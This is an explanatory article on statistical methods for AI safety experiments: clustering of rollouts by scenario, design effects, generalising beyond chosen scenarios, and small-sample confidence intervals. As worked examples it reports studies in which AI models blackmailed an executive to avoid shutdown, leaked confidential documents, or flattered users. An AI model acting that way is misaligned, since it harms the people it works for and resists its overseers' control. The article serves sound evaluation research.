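# Inference from few scenarios and few models in AI safety experiments

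## Scenarios, rollouts and models: what counts as an observation

Many AI safety experiments measure how often a language model does something its developers would not want, such as lying to a user or leaking a confidential file. Researchers write a test situation, or scenario, which consists of a prompt, a setting (usually fictional) and any tools the model may use. They run the model in the scenario repeatedly and score whether the behaviour occurred in each run, or rollout. Language models pick their words partly at random, so rollouts of the same scenario vary, and researchers calculate how often the behaviour occurred, for example in 22 of 100 rollouts.

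Adding rollouts to an existing scenario is easy, but new scenarios take work and few models are worth testing. Experiments therefore often have hundreds of rollouts but only a handful of scenarios or models. The proper width of an error bar depends on the amount of independent evidence, and 600 rollouts of six scenarios may provide far less than 600 independent observations would. The unit is the thing whose number determines how uncertain a claim is. It is often the scenario when the claim is about how one model tends to behave, and it is the model when the claim is about frontier models in general.

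### What a hundred rollouts share

Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* study (2025) placed 16 models in the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm and measured how often they resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, with 100 samples for each rate. All 100 samples of the blackmail scenario contain the same executive, extramarital affair and imminent shutdown. The researchers also wrote emails implying that the chief executive was out of reach and that honest persuasion had already failed, and they kept revising the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own Claude models more likely to misbehave. If a model blackmails in 80 of those samples, it has a strong tendency to blackmail in that scenario, but the repeated samples add very little evidence about what it would do with a different executive and a secret less useful for blackmail.

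Wording alone can change the result. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed under the main prompt, but it did so in 12% of samples after a small addition to the prompt. Another thousand rollouts of the original prompt would not have revealed this effect.

Rollouts of the same scenario are independent given that scenario, because the model has no memory of earlier runs and each rollout is like another flip of the same biased coin. They become dependent when the question is about scenarios in general. Each scenario then has its own coin, and one flip carries information about all the other flips of that coin. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) denies that repeated runs of one prompt are independent trials at all, since they sample from the same distribution. But repeated sampling from one distribution is ordinarily what independence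 means, so the objection applies only when the claim extends beyond that prompt.

Counting such repeats as separate evidence is a mistake called pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) takes from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. It can happen with models as well as rollouts. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), a paper on attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, warns against counting four models run on three tasks as twelve observations, because the four runs of one task share that task's structure.

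### Standard errors, intervals, p-values and the bootstrap

The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the results we would get by repeating an experiment many times with fresh data. For an average of n independent observations, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n. For yes-or-no outcomes with rate p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for language-model tests and treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The standard error then describes how far the average from another draw would typically be from the population average.

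A confidence interval is a range around the estimate. The usual 95% version, which Miller recommends, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. The multiplier comes from the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve; six observations are few for this approximation. Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value over repeated experiments. If the standard error is six times too small, a nominal 95% interval will have far lower coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage describes the procedure over a long run of valid uses, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

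A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if every assumption of the analysis were correct, including the hypothesis under test (usually that there is no difference). As Greenland and colleagues point out, a tiny p-value does not show which assumption failed. It may be tiny because there is a real difference, or because the analyst treated correlated rollouts as independent.

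The bootstrap uses simulation instead of formulas. A computer draws many new data sets from the observed one, at random and with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each. The spread of these estimates is used to approximate the spread that repeated experiments would produce.

### Six scenarios and 600 rollouts

An evaluator might write six scenarios, run one model 100 times in each, and find that it misbehaves in 0, 4, 10, 22, 38 and 70 of the rollouts, an average rate of 24%. These numbers are invented, but their unevenness is realistic. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in its espionage setting, the model leaked documents in 84, 60, 57, 26, 20, 18, 9 and 2% of samples. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pools results from 12 models over 40 scenarios, with misconduct rates ranging from 25% in a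 scenario about allocating healthcare resources to 83% in one about an education assistant.

An analyst who treats the 600 rollouts as independent gets a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/600) = 0.0174, or 1.74 percentage points. The analyst can instead compute one rate per scenario. The six rates have a standard deviation of 26.4 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 10.8 points, about six times as large. Miller recommends the second calculation, which averages the repeated answers to each question and then computes the standard error across questions. The larger standard error applies to claims about the wider set of scenarios that the evaluator might have written, not to claims about these six alone. The US standards agency NIST calls the first target generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy.

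A rough check is to leave out the scenario with 70 misbehaving rollouts, which lowers the average from 24% to 14.8%. This drop of about nine points is more than five times the smaller standard error but less than the larger one.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the design effect here is (10.8/1.74)², or about 38. Dividing 600 by 38 gives an effective sample size of about 16, so the 600 rollouts provide roughly as much information about the model's general tendency as 16 independent ones would.

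The same number follows from the correlation between rollouts. A cluster is a group of observations that may be correlated with each other but that the analyst treats as independent of every other group. Here each scenario's 100 rollouts form one cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between clusters, and it is also the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. Add up the M rollouts of one scenario. The variance of the sum contains M terms for the rollouts' own variances and M(M − 1) terms for the covariances between pairs, each equal to ρ times one variance. With independent rollouts only the first M terms would be there. Dividing one total by the other gives

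design effect = 1 + (M − 1)ρ

With M = 100 there are 9,900 covariance terms against 100 variances, which is why even a small correlation can dominate. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same expression under its econometric name, the Moulton factor, and warn that the error from ignoring clusters can be enormous when clusters are large. Setting 1 + 99ρ equal to 38 yields ρ ≈ 0.38. (Dividing the variance between scenarios by the sum of the between and within variances, as Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, do, gives about 0.36. With so few scenarios, small differences in the formulas show up in the second decimal.)

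The correlation is also visible without a formula. If one of the six scenarios is picked at random, a single rollout has a 24% chance of misbehaving. If it does misbehave, the next rollout of the same scenario has a 48% chance, because the first one probably came from a scenario with a high rate of misbehaviour.

The results for Anthropic's eight goals are similar. Treating the 800 samples as independent would give a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 10.2 points when it is calculated across the eight goals, a design effect of 37. There may be fewer than eight independent observations, since the goals form four opposing pairs within one fictional setting.

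### More rollouts or more scenarios

Write G for the number of scenarios, m for the rollouts in each, τ for the between-scenario standard deviation (how much the true rate varies from one scenario to another) and σ² for the average variance of single rollouts within a scenario. Then

variance of the average = τ²/G + σ²/(G × m)

Miller uses this decomposition, as do Mustahsan and colleagues. In the six-scenario example, σ² is about 0.125, the average of p(1 − p) over the six rates with a small-sample correction. The six observed rates have a variance of 0.0698. Subtracting the part due to rollout noise, 0.125/100, leaves τ² ≈ 0.0685, so τ is about 26 percentage points. The first term of the formula is then 0.0114, and the second, which is the only one that more rollouts shrink, is 0.0002.

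| Scenarios | Rollouts per scenario | Total rollouts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 10.8 |
| 6 | unlimited | unlimited | 10.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 7.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 3.7 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.8 |

Going from 10 rollouts per scenario to 100 reduces the standard error by 0.8 of a point, and going from 100 to infinity reduces it by another 0.1. Twelve scenarios with ten rollouts each give a smaller standard error than six scenarios with any number of rollouts. The naive standard error of 1.74 is about right for an experiment with 600 different scenarios, each run once, as the last row shows. All these figures are calculated as if τ were known, although six scenarios give only a rough estimate of it.

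Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate. In their example, with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, 100 tasks with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 trials each. The calculation assumes that adding a new task takes no more effort than running an old one again, which is rarely true of hand-written safety scenarios.

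Repeated runs add limited information in other settings too. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge each item ten times. On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Under their fitted model, this figure could not exceed two however many judgments were added.

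Repeated rollouts are still useful, because one rollout is a poor guide to its own scenario. *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether assistants flatter users or give in to them, reran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, and only 49–62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time. Miller's rule is to add rollouts until σ²/m is small next to τ². In the six-scenario example, ten rollouts per scenario bring σ²/m to 0.013, against a τ² of 0.069, which is probably good enough for estimating the average. Comparisons between models can require more rollouts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels, and the noise from random answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over more answers helps a lot.

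The effect of clustering also differs between tests, so an evaluator has to measure the intraclass correlation for each one. Mustahsan and colleagues report values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tool use. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, reports a median of only 0.08 for scenarios. Even at 0.08, running 100 rollouts per scenario would give a design effect of about 9 and make the naive standard error three times too small. The 0.08 covers only the difficulty that all models share. Differences in which scenarios are hard for each model account for a further 11% of the variance at the median, and for a claim about a single model this also counts as between-scenario variance.

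### Why scenarios and models are few

Good scenarios take work to produce. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of alignment under pressure, researchers combined automated generation, exploratory probing with an auditing tool and hand-written cases based on documented incidents, then recruited 100 people to judge realism, with five raters per scenario. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated workplaces, ran models in them and reviewed the transcripts by hand before choosing their case studies. Their frequency plots use 20 runs per model of one fixed scenario, and they state that the error bars cover only how much the results might change with another 20 runs. Automated generation reduces this work, but scenarios that one generator produces from one description of a behaviour may resemble each other, in which case the scenarios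 are themselves clustered by generator and description.

Runs cost money too, especially when an agent works through many steps. For this reason, Mustahsan and colleagues used a sample of 50 of the 824 questions in one benchmark, and cut the trials per question from 64 to 8 for an expensive research agent.

Evaluators have little control over how many frontier models exist. Lynch and colleagues tested 14 models from six developers, and six of the models were versions of Claude. Models from one developer may well share training data and methods, so a behaviour that appears in five Claude models is weaker evidence about the industry than the same behaviour in models from five companies. The 14 models probably amount to fewer than 14 independent cases, but it is hard to say how many.

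## Deciding what the result should generalise to

After the six-scenario experiment, "the model misbehaves 24% of the time" could describe these six scenarios, all the scenarios the evaluator might have written, or the next scenario the model encounters. Some readers only want to know whether the model ever misbehaves this way. The uncertainty depends on which of these questions the 600 rollouts are used to answer.

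### Four claims from 600 rollouts

If the claim is about the average rate on exactly these six scenarios, a repeat of the experiment would keep the scenarios and collect new rollouts. The τ²/G term therefore drops out of the variance, leaving σ²/(G × m). The standard error is √(0.125/600), or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 21% to 27%. Pooling the rollouts gave a standard error of 1.74 points, which is slightly too large for this claim because pooling treats the fixed differences between the six scenarios as noise.

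If the claim is about the average over a wider population of scenarios, a repetition would bring new scenarios as well as new rollouts. The standard error is then 10.8 points and the interval runs from 3% to 45%. (The intervals here all use the multiplier 1.96, to keep them comparable. With six scenarios the right multiplier is larger.)

The rate in the next new scenario is more uncertain still, because it may lie far from the average. Its variance around the estimated average is τ² plus the squared standard error, 0.0685 + 0.0116, which gives a standard deviation of 28 points and an interval from −31% to 79%. A rate cannot be negative, so the normal curve is a poor description, and ranking the scenarios gives a better interval. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the seventh scenario from the other six, it is equally likely to take any place when the seven are ranked by observed rate.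 It therefore has at most one chance in seven of landing above all the others and at most one in seven of landing below them. This leaves a probability of at least 5/7, or 71%, that its rate over 100 rollouts will fall between 0 and 70%, the range of the first six. For G scenarios the figure is (G − 1)/(G + 1), so an evaluator needs 39 scenarios for their range to cover the next one 95% of the time. Adding scenarios improves the estimate of how much the rates vary but does not reduce that variation.

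One genuine instance is enough to show that the behaviour can occur, and the example has 144. The remaining doubt is whether they were scored correctly. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless rollouts will produce some positives even in a scenario where the model never misbehaves, so somebody should read the transcripts. Showing that the model does not behave this way requires many scenarios. If one in ten relevant scenarios would provoke the behaviour, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that none of six scenarios would. It takes 29 scenarios to bring that chance below 5%.

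| Claim | 95% interval | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate on these six scenarios | 21–27% | More rollouts |
| Average rate over a wider population | 3–45% | More scenarios |
| Rate in the next new scenario | 0–79% | More scenarios, up to a limit set by τ |
| The behaviour can occur | None needed | Checking the transcripts |

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

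*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. The top two rows of the table are these same quantities, with misbehaviour rate in place of accuracy.

The report's regression-free estimators work from plain averages, without fitting a statistical model. The estimate itself is the mean of the question scores, and the two accuracies differ in the standard error that belongs with it. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between repeated answers to the same question counts. For generalized accuracy, the variation between questions counts too. NIST compares these estimators with the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of all results by the square root of the number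 of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the shortcut gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. More trials per question narrow the generalized interval somewhat. (Mixed models, which the report also tests, narrow it further at the price of extra assumptions.)

NIST also points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, suppose a second model misbehaves in 0%, 2%, 22%, 16%, 60% and 74% of its rollouts in the six scenarios. Its average is 29%, five points more than the original model's. On these six scenarios, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from 1 to 9 points, so the second model is worse. But the differences in the individual scenarios are 0, −2, 12, −6, 22 and 4 points, and their spread gives a standard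 error of 4.2 points. The interval is then −3 to 13 points, so another six scenarios might well have put the models in the opposite order.

Two tasks can also have the same average score but different mixtures of the two kinds of variation. The 22 models in the report's data averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard test, one on reading small tables and the other on judging logical arguments. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. With equal numbers of questions and trials, the table task should therefore give the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy and the wider one for generalized accuracy.

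NIST lets the evaluator decide what a result should generalise to, but notes that evaluators often want to treat their questions as representative of a larger set. Safety researchers usually want this too, since few are interested only in how a model treats the fictional executive in one scenario.

### The same mistake with words and pictures

In 1964 the psychologist Coleman observed that many studies of verbal behaviour have little scientific value if their conclusions hold only for the words used, and that researchers rarely ran the tests needed to generalise beyond those words. Herbert Clark made this complaint famous in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is a fixed effect if the levels in the experiment are the only ones of interest, and a random effect if they stand for a larger population.

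An experimenter might measure how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, then run the usual test of whether the difference is consistent across participants. If nouns and verbs in general take equally long to read, but these 20 nouns happen to be easier than these 20 verbs, nearly every participant will read the nouns faster. The p-value will be tiny, and recruiting more participants will make it smaller still, even though the difference is specific to these 40 words. In a safety experiment, rollouts correspond to the participants and scenarios to the words.

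Clark's remedy combined F1, which tests the effect against variation across participants, with F2, which tests it against variation across words. The combined statistic, min F′ = F1 × F2/(F1 + F2), is always smaller than either, so an effect has to hold across both people and words. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that F1 or F2 alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test meant to err 5% of the time would err at least half the time. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another, which makes real effects easier to miss.

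Treating test items as a random effect is now well established in psycholinguistics, according to *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*. Other fields were slower to adopt it. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni reanalysed brain-imaging data with stimuli as a random effect. The standardized effects were much smaller than in the standard analysis, despite fairly large samples of people, which they attributed to the small number of stimuli. They remark that most researchers would doubt a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many do the equivalent with stimuli.

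Tal Yarkoni makes this point more generally in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists model the variation between people but rarely the variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalise over those too. Their conclusions are therefore broader than their analyses support. Safety experiments can have the same problem. If all six scenarios share one fictional company, one set of tools and one automated grader, an interval computed across scenarios leaves out whatever would change with a different company, set of tools or grader.

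Whether to treat repeated measurements as a sample of something wider depends on the claim the researcher intends to make. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, distinguishes repetitions of the same experience, which nobody wants to generalise beyond, from stimuli that represent others of their kind.

### Sampling and assignment

Economists reached a similar position by asking when to cluster standard errors. They routinely cluster by US state but not by gender, although earnings are correlated within both. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that correlation alone cannot justify this difference. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from the whole country and averages their earnings. Clustering by state would enlarge the standard error because people in the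 same state earn similar amounts, but the theory of random sampling shows that the ordinary standard error is already correct. Abadie and colleagues argue that the decision to cluster should depend on sampling (whether the population of interest contains clusters that the researcher left out) and assignment (whether whole clusters received a treatment together).

The 2017 draft of the paper illustrates the point about sampling with a simulation. Abadie and colleagues built a population of 100 clusters with 100,000 units each. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the units 10,000 times. Intervals from unclustered standard errors contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, so their intervals were much wider than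 necessary and contained the true average effect every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been the right ones. The draft concludes that both kinds of standard error are correct, "but for different estimands", that is, for different quantities being estimated.

The evaluator cannot tell from the sample which case applies, because it contains no information about unsampled clusters. In the six-scenario example, the intraclass correlation of 0.38 means that clustering makes a large difference to the standard error, but whether to cluster depends on whether the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about scenarios outside the six.

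When a study covers a fraction q of all the clusters of interest, Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is q times the variance that applies when every cluster is in the sample, plus 1 − q times the clustered variance. For a simple average, this is the finite-population correction used in survey statistics. If the evaluator had written 12 scenarios, picked six at random to run, and wanted the average for all 12, q would be one half and the standard error would be 7.7 points. With 60 written and six run, the standard error would be 10.2, close to the 10.8 for an unlimited population.

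When an experiment compares conditions, the unit of analysis also depends on how conditions are assigned to scenarios. An evaluator might want to know whether a warning about monitoring reduces misbehaviour across six scenarios. If three scenarios carry the warning and three do not, any difference may simply reflect which scenarios got it, so the scenario is the unit even for a claim about these six. If every scenario runs both with and without the warning, the evaluator can compare conditions within each scenario, and the rollout can be the unit for a claim about these six. A claim about other scenarios still has to account for the fact that the warning's effect may vary between scenarios.

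Not all econometricians accept this framework. MacKinnon and colleagues follow the traditional, model-based one, in which the data are one outcome of a random process and the aim is to learn about that process. The two frameworks differ when a researcher has data from all 50 states, but they mostly agree about handwritten scenarios, where the process that produced six could have produced others. MacKinnon and colleagues also warn about the level of clustering. Clustering too finely, for example by prompt wording when several wordings belong to one scenario, leads to far too many false positives. Clustering too coarsely makes intervals unnecessarily long and, when there are few clusters, can also produce false positives.

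### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The analysis so far treats the six scenarios as a sample, but nobody drew them at random from a larger set. Evaluators write scenarios to provoke a behaviour, keep the ones that do and revise the ones that don't, as Anthropic's researchers did in the blackmail experiment. It is therefore unclear what population of scenarios the interval from 3% to 45% describes.

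The objection is right that no standard error can turn such an average into the rate at which the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Selection also distorts the average for the scenarios themselves. If the evaluator had discarded the two scenarios with rates of 0 and 4% as failures, the remaining four would average 35% instead of 24%, with a standard error of 13 points, and a reader could not tell from the data that any were missing. The larger τ is, the more an unrepresentative sample can distort the average. If the model behaved almost identically in every scenario, any six would do, but here the rates range from 0 to 70%.

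However, the objection does not justify returning to the narrow interval for a broad claim. A haphazard sample is a worse basis for generalising than a random one, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the clustered standard error. Evaluators can respond in three ways, each with a drawback.

Researchers can state the assumption that their scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the scenarios' labels would not change what anyone expected of them before seeing results. The rank argument for the seventh scenario relied on this. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable series behaves as if each scenario's rate were an independent draw from one unknown distribution, which is what the formulas require. The population is then something like "scenarios this team would write by this procedure", but it is imaginary, and no one can fully test the assumption. The assumption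 fails if the team tuned later scenarios on the results of earlier ones. It also fails if half of the scenarios give the model a goal that conflicts with its instructions and half do not. Exchangeability may then still hold within each half, but each half has only three scenarios. A team can make the assumption more believable by fixing its scenarios before running the model and reporting the ones that produced nothing.

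Evaluators can also define a narrower population and sample from it at random. For example, ten goals, eight threats and five companies combine into 400 scenarios, from which evaluators can randomly draw 40. Random sampling justifies the interval without assuming exchangeability, but the result applies only to those 400 scenarios. If the scenarios closely resemble each other, τ will be small and the interval short, mainly because of that similarity rather than anything about the model. Readers will be tempted to apply the interval to scenarios outside the 400.

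The remaining option is to report only the rate on the fixed set, as Lynch and colleagues do when they say that their error bars cover only another 20 runs. This requires no assumption about a population, and it is the honest choice when a team tuned its scenarios until they worked. But it leaves out most of what readers want to know, which was Coleman's complaint. The abstract and title also have to be limited to the fixed set, and it is easy to write "the model blackmails" there instead of "the model blackmailed in this scenario".

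Of these, exchangeability seems the most useful default when a team wrote its scenarios without looking at results, provided the team publishes the rate for each scenario alongside the average. Readers who reject the assumption can then use the separate rates.

### A single scenario

With only one scenario, we can estimate the uncertainty in the misbehaviour rate for that scenario, but not for the average over a wider population of scenarios. In the scenario where the model misbehaved in 22 of 100 rollouts, the standard error for that scenario's rate is 4.1 points, and the interval runs from 14% to 30%. As an estimate of the wider average, the same 22% has variance τ² + σ²/m, and the data contain no information about τ², the variance between scenarios. The usual formula for estimating τ² divides by G − 1, which is zero. The data could come from a model that misbehaves 22% of the time in every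 scenario, or from one whose rates range from 0 to 100% and happen to be 22% in this one, and even ten thousand more rollouts of the same scenario would not distinguish them.

An analyst has to borrow τ from elsewhere. It is 26 points in the six-scenario example, and Anthropic's eight espionage goals imply about 29. With a τ of 26, the interval for the wider average runs from below zero to 74%. Its width comes almost entirely from the borrowed τ, so the analyst has to defend the assumption that the new behaviour varies as much as the old one did. Rewording the same scenario 20 times does not provide an estimate of τ, because it measures how much the rate varies with wording, not between situations. The rank argument shows only that the next scenario is as likely to come out above 22% as below it.

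A comparison can have the same weakness even when there are several scenarios. If an evaluator tries a new safety instruction in one scenario and uses five others as controls, they can't separate the instruction's effect from the peculiarities of that scenario. MacKinnon and colleagues call inference with a single treated cluster extremely unreliable, and advise that we should probably not believe an estimate that can't be computed without one particular cluster.

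A single scenario is still enough to prove that a behaviour can occur. An evaluator can also use it to test whether a change to the prompt alters the behaviour in that scenario, by running both versions of the prompt.

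## Putting an interval on one model's rate: why the normal approximation fails on small sets

Every 95% interval so far has used the multiplier of 1.96 that Miller recommends, whether the standard error came from 600 rollouts or six scenario rates. Miller applies this normal interval to any scores with finite variance when there are many questions, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average.

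When questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, Miller replaces the ordinary standard error (SE) with a clustered one:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers in the same group, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the overall average. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On the reading tests DROP and RACE-H, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one and only 10% larger, respectively. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the unit of randomization, which for these tests is the passage.

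Under Miller's rules, the appropriate standard error is the 10.8 points calculated across scenarios, not the pooled 1.74 points. But even this clustered standard error may be unreliable, because the example has only six scenarios to use as groups, whereas DROP and RACE-H have hundreds of passages each.

### Testing the intervals on simulated data

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal intervals are usually much too narrow on small test sets. They used simulated data, where the true rate is known, so they could count how often an interval contained it. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no answers), and they repeated this with five random seeds. For every data set, they computed several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels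 from 80% to 99.5%.

The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than intended. With 100 answers, 95% normal intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller sets. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to the intended coverage at all four set sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary and contained the true rate more often than intended.

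Much of the shortfall in coverage comes from intervals with zero width. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all possible counts, and a set of three answers has 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes with a probability of one quarter each. With 0 or 3 successes, the normal interval has no width, as the next part explains, so it misses the true rate. Its coverage therefore can't exceed 50% with three answers. With ten answers, 2 of the 11 possible counts give a zero-width interval, and with 100 answers, 2 of 101 do. At 100 answers, these intervals account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses, which is most of the excess over the intended 5.

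The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this experiment because it assumes beforehand that all rates are equally likely, and the simulation drew the true rates that way. When true rates come from the distribution a Bayesian method assumes, its 95% intervals must contain them 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further tests in which the true rates were concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17% while the method kept its original assumption. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small sets, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the sets grew, and the intervals generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal intervals did. Results were similar when the true rate was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each. The Wilson interval needs no assumption about which rates are likely, and it also did well in the main experiment, so the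 case against the normal interval doesn't depend on the Bayesian interval's advantage.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from separate simulations. The normal interval's coverage was consistently below 95% and varied erratically with the true rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%.

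Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals work when a test has thousands of questions, but they don't name a size at which the method becomes safe, since that depends on the context. They add that the alternatives are as easy to compute and do no worse on large sets. Miller also wrote with large sets in mind, and a worked example in the paper suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. The disagreement is about what to do with small sets, which safety experiments usually use.

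### How the normal interval goes wrong

The simplest failure occurs when the behaviour appears in none of the rollouts or in all of them. The estimated standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed rate and N the number of rollouts. If p̂ is 0 or 1, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The first of the six scenarios had no misbehaviour in 100 rollouts, so its normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 rollouts can't rule out a low rate of misbehaviour. The bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample also contains only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues also found zero-width intervals in real results, on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

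A second problem appears when the count is low but not zero. The normal interval is symmetric, so its lower limit falls below zero whenever p̂ is less than 1/(1 + N/1.96²). With 14 or more rollouts, this happens for any count from one to three. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible values but doesn't change the upper limit, which is often too low.

The normal approximation fails on small sets because it estimates the standard error from the same p̂ that the interval is centered on. When chance makes p̂ too low, the estimated standard error is also too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow to compensate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of rollouts and an evaluator runs 30. The evaluator will see exactly one misbehaving rollout 14% of the time. The estimated rate is then 3.3% with a standard error of 3.3 points, and the upper limit is 9.8%, just below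 the true rate. Using the true rate to calculate the standard error would give 5.5 points and an upper limit of 14%. The counts whose intervals miss 10% have a total probability of 19%, so the coverage is 81%.

The failure of the normal approximation matters more for safety experiments than the average over uniformly drawn rates suggests. Evaluators often measure behaviours that developers have tried to train away, so true rates are often near zero, where the normal interval performs worst.

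### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the circular use of p̂. For each possible true rate p, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/N), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

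(p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))) / (1 + z²/N)

The centre of the Wilson interval shifts from p̂ towards 50%, roughly as if the evaluator had seen two more rollouts with the behaviour and two more without it. If p̂ is zero, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(N + z²), so it still has a sensible width. Its limits always stay between 0 and 100%.

Clopper and Pearson's 95% interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or a lower one is 2.5%. Its lower limit is the true rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or a higher one is 2.5%. For S occurrences in N rollouts, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of the Beta(S, N − S + 1) distribution, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(S + 1, N − S). If S = 0, the lower limit is zero, and if S = N, the upper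 limit is 100%. The interval has at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but it is often wider than it needs to be.

The Bayesian version begins with the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely before the experiment. After S occurrences in N rollouts, the distribution of the true rate becomes

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

and its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the limits. This is a credible interval, which means that the true rate lies inside it with a probability of 95% if the initial assumption was right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or Wilson.

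Applied to three of the six scenarios, and to the 10% rate with 30 rollouts, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 70 of 100 | Coverage, true rate 10%, 30 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0–0% | 0.2–7.8% | 61–79% | 81% |
| Wilson | 0–3.7% | 1.6–9.8% | 60–78% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0–3.6% | 1.1–9.9% | 60–79% | 99% |
| Beta, flat start | 0–3.6% | 1.6–9.8% | 60–78% | 97% |

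The choice of interval hardly matters for the scenario with 70 misbehaving rollouts. For the scenarios with 0 and 4, the normal interval is clearly worse than the other three intervals, which are close enough that an evaluator can pick any of them.

But all four treat rollouts as independent, so they apply only to the rate within one scenario. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, computes Wilson intervals from 30 runs per condition. Where the behaviour appeared in all 30 runs, the interval is 88.6% to 100%. The study used a single written situation, and it rightly states that the intervals are no basis for inference across scenarios.

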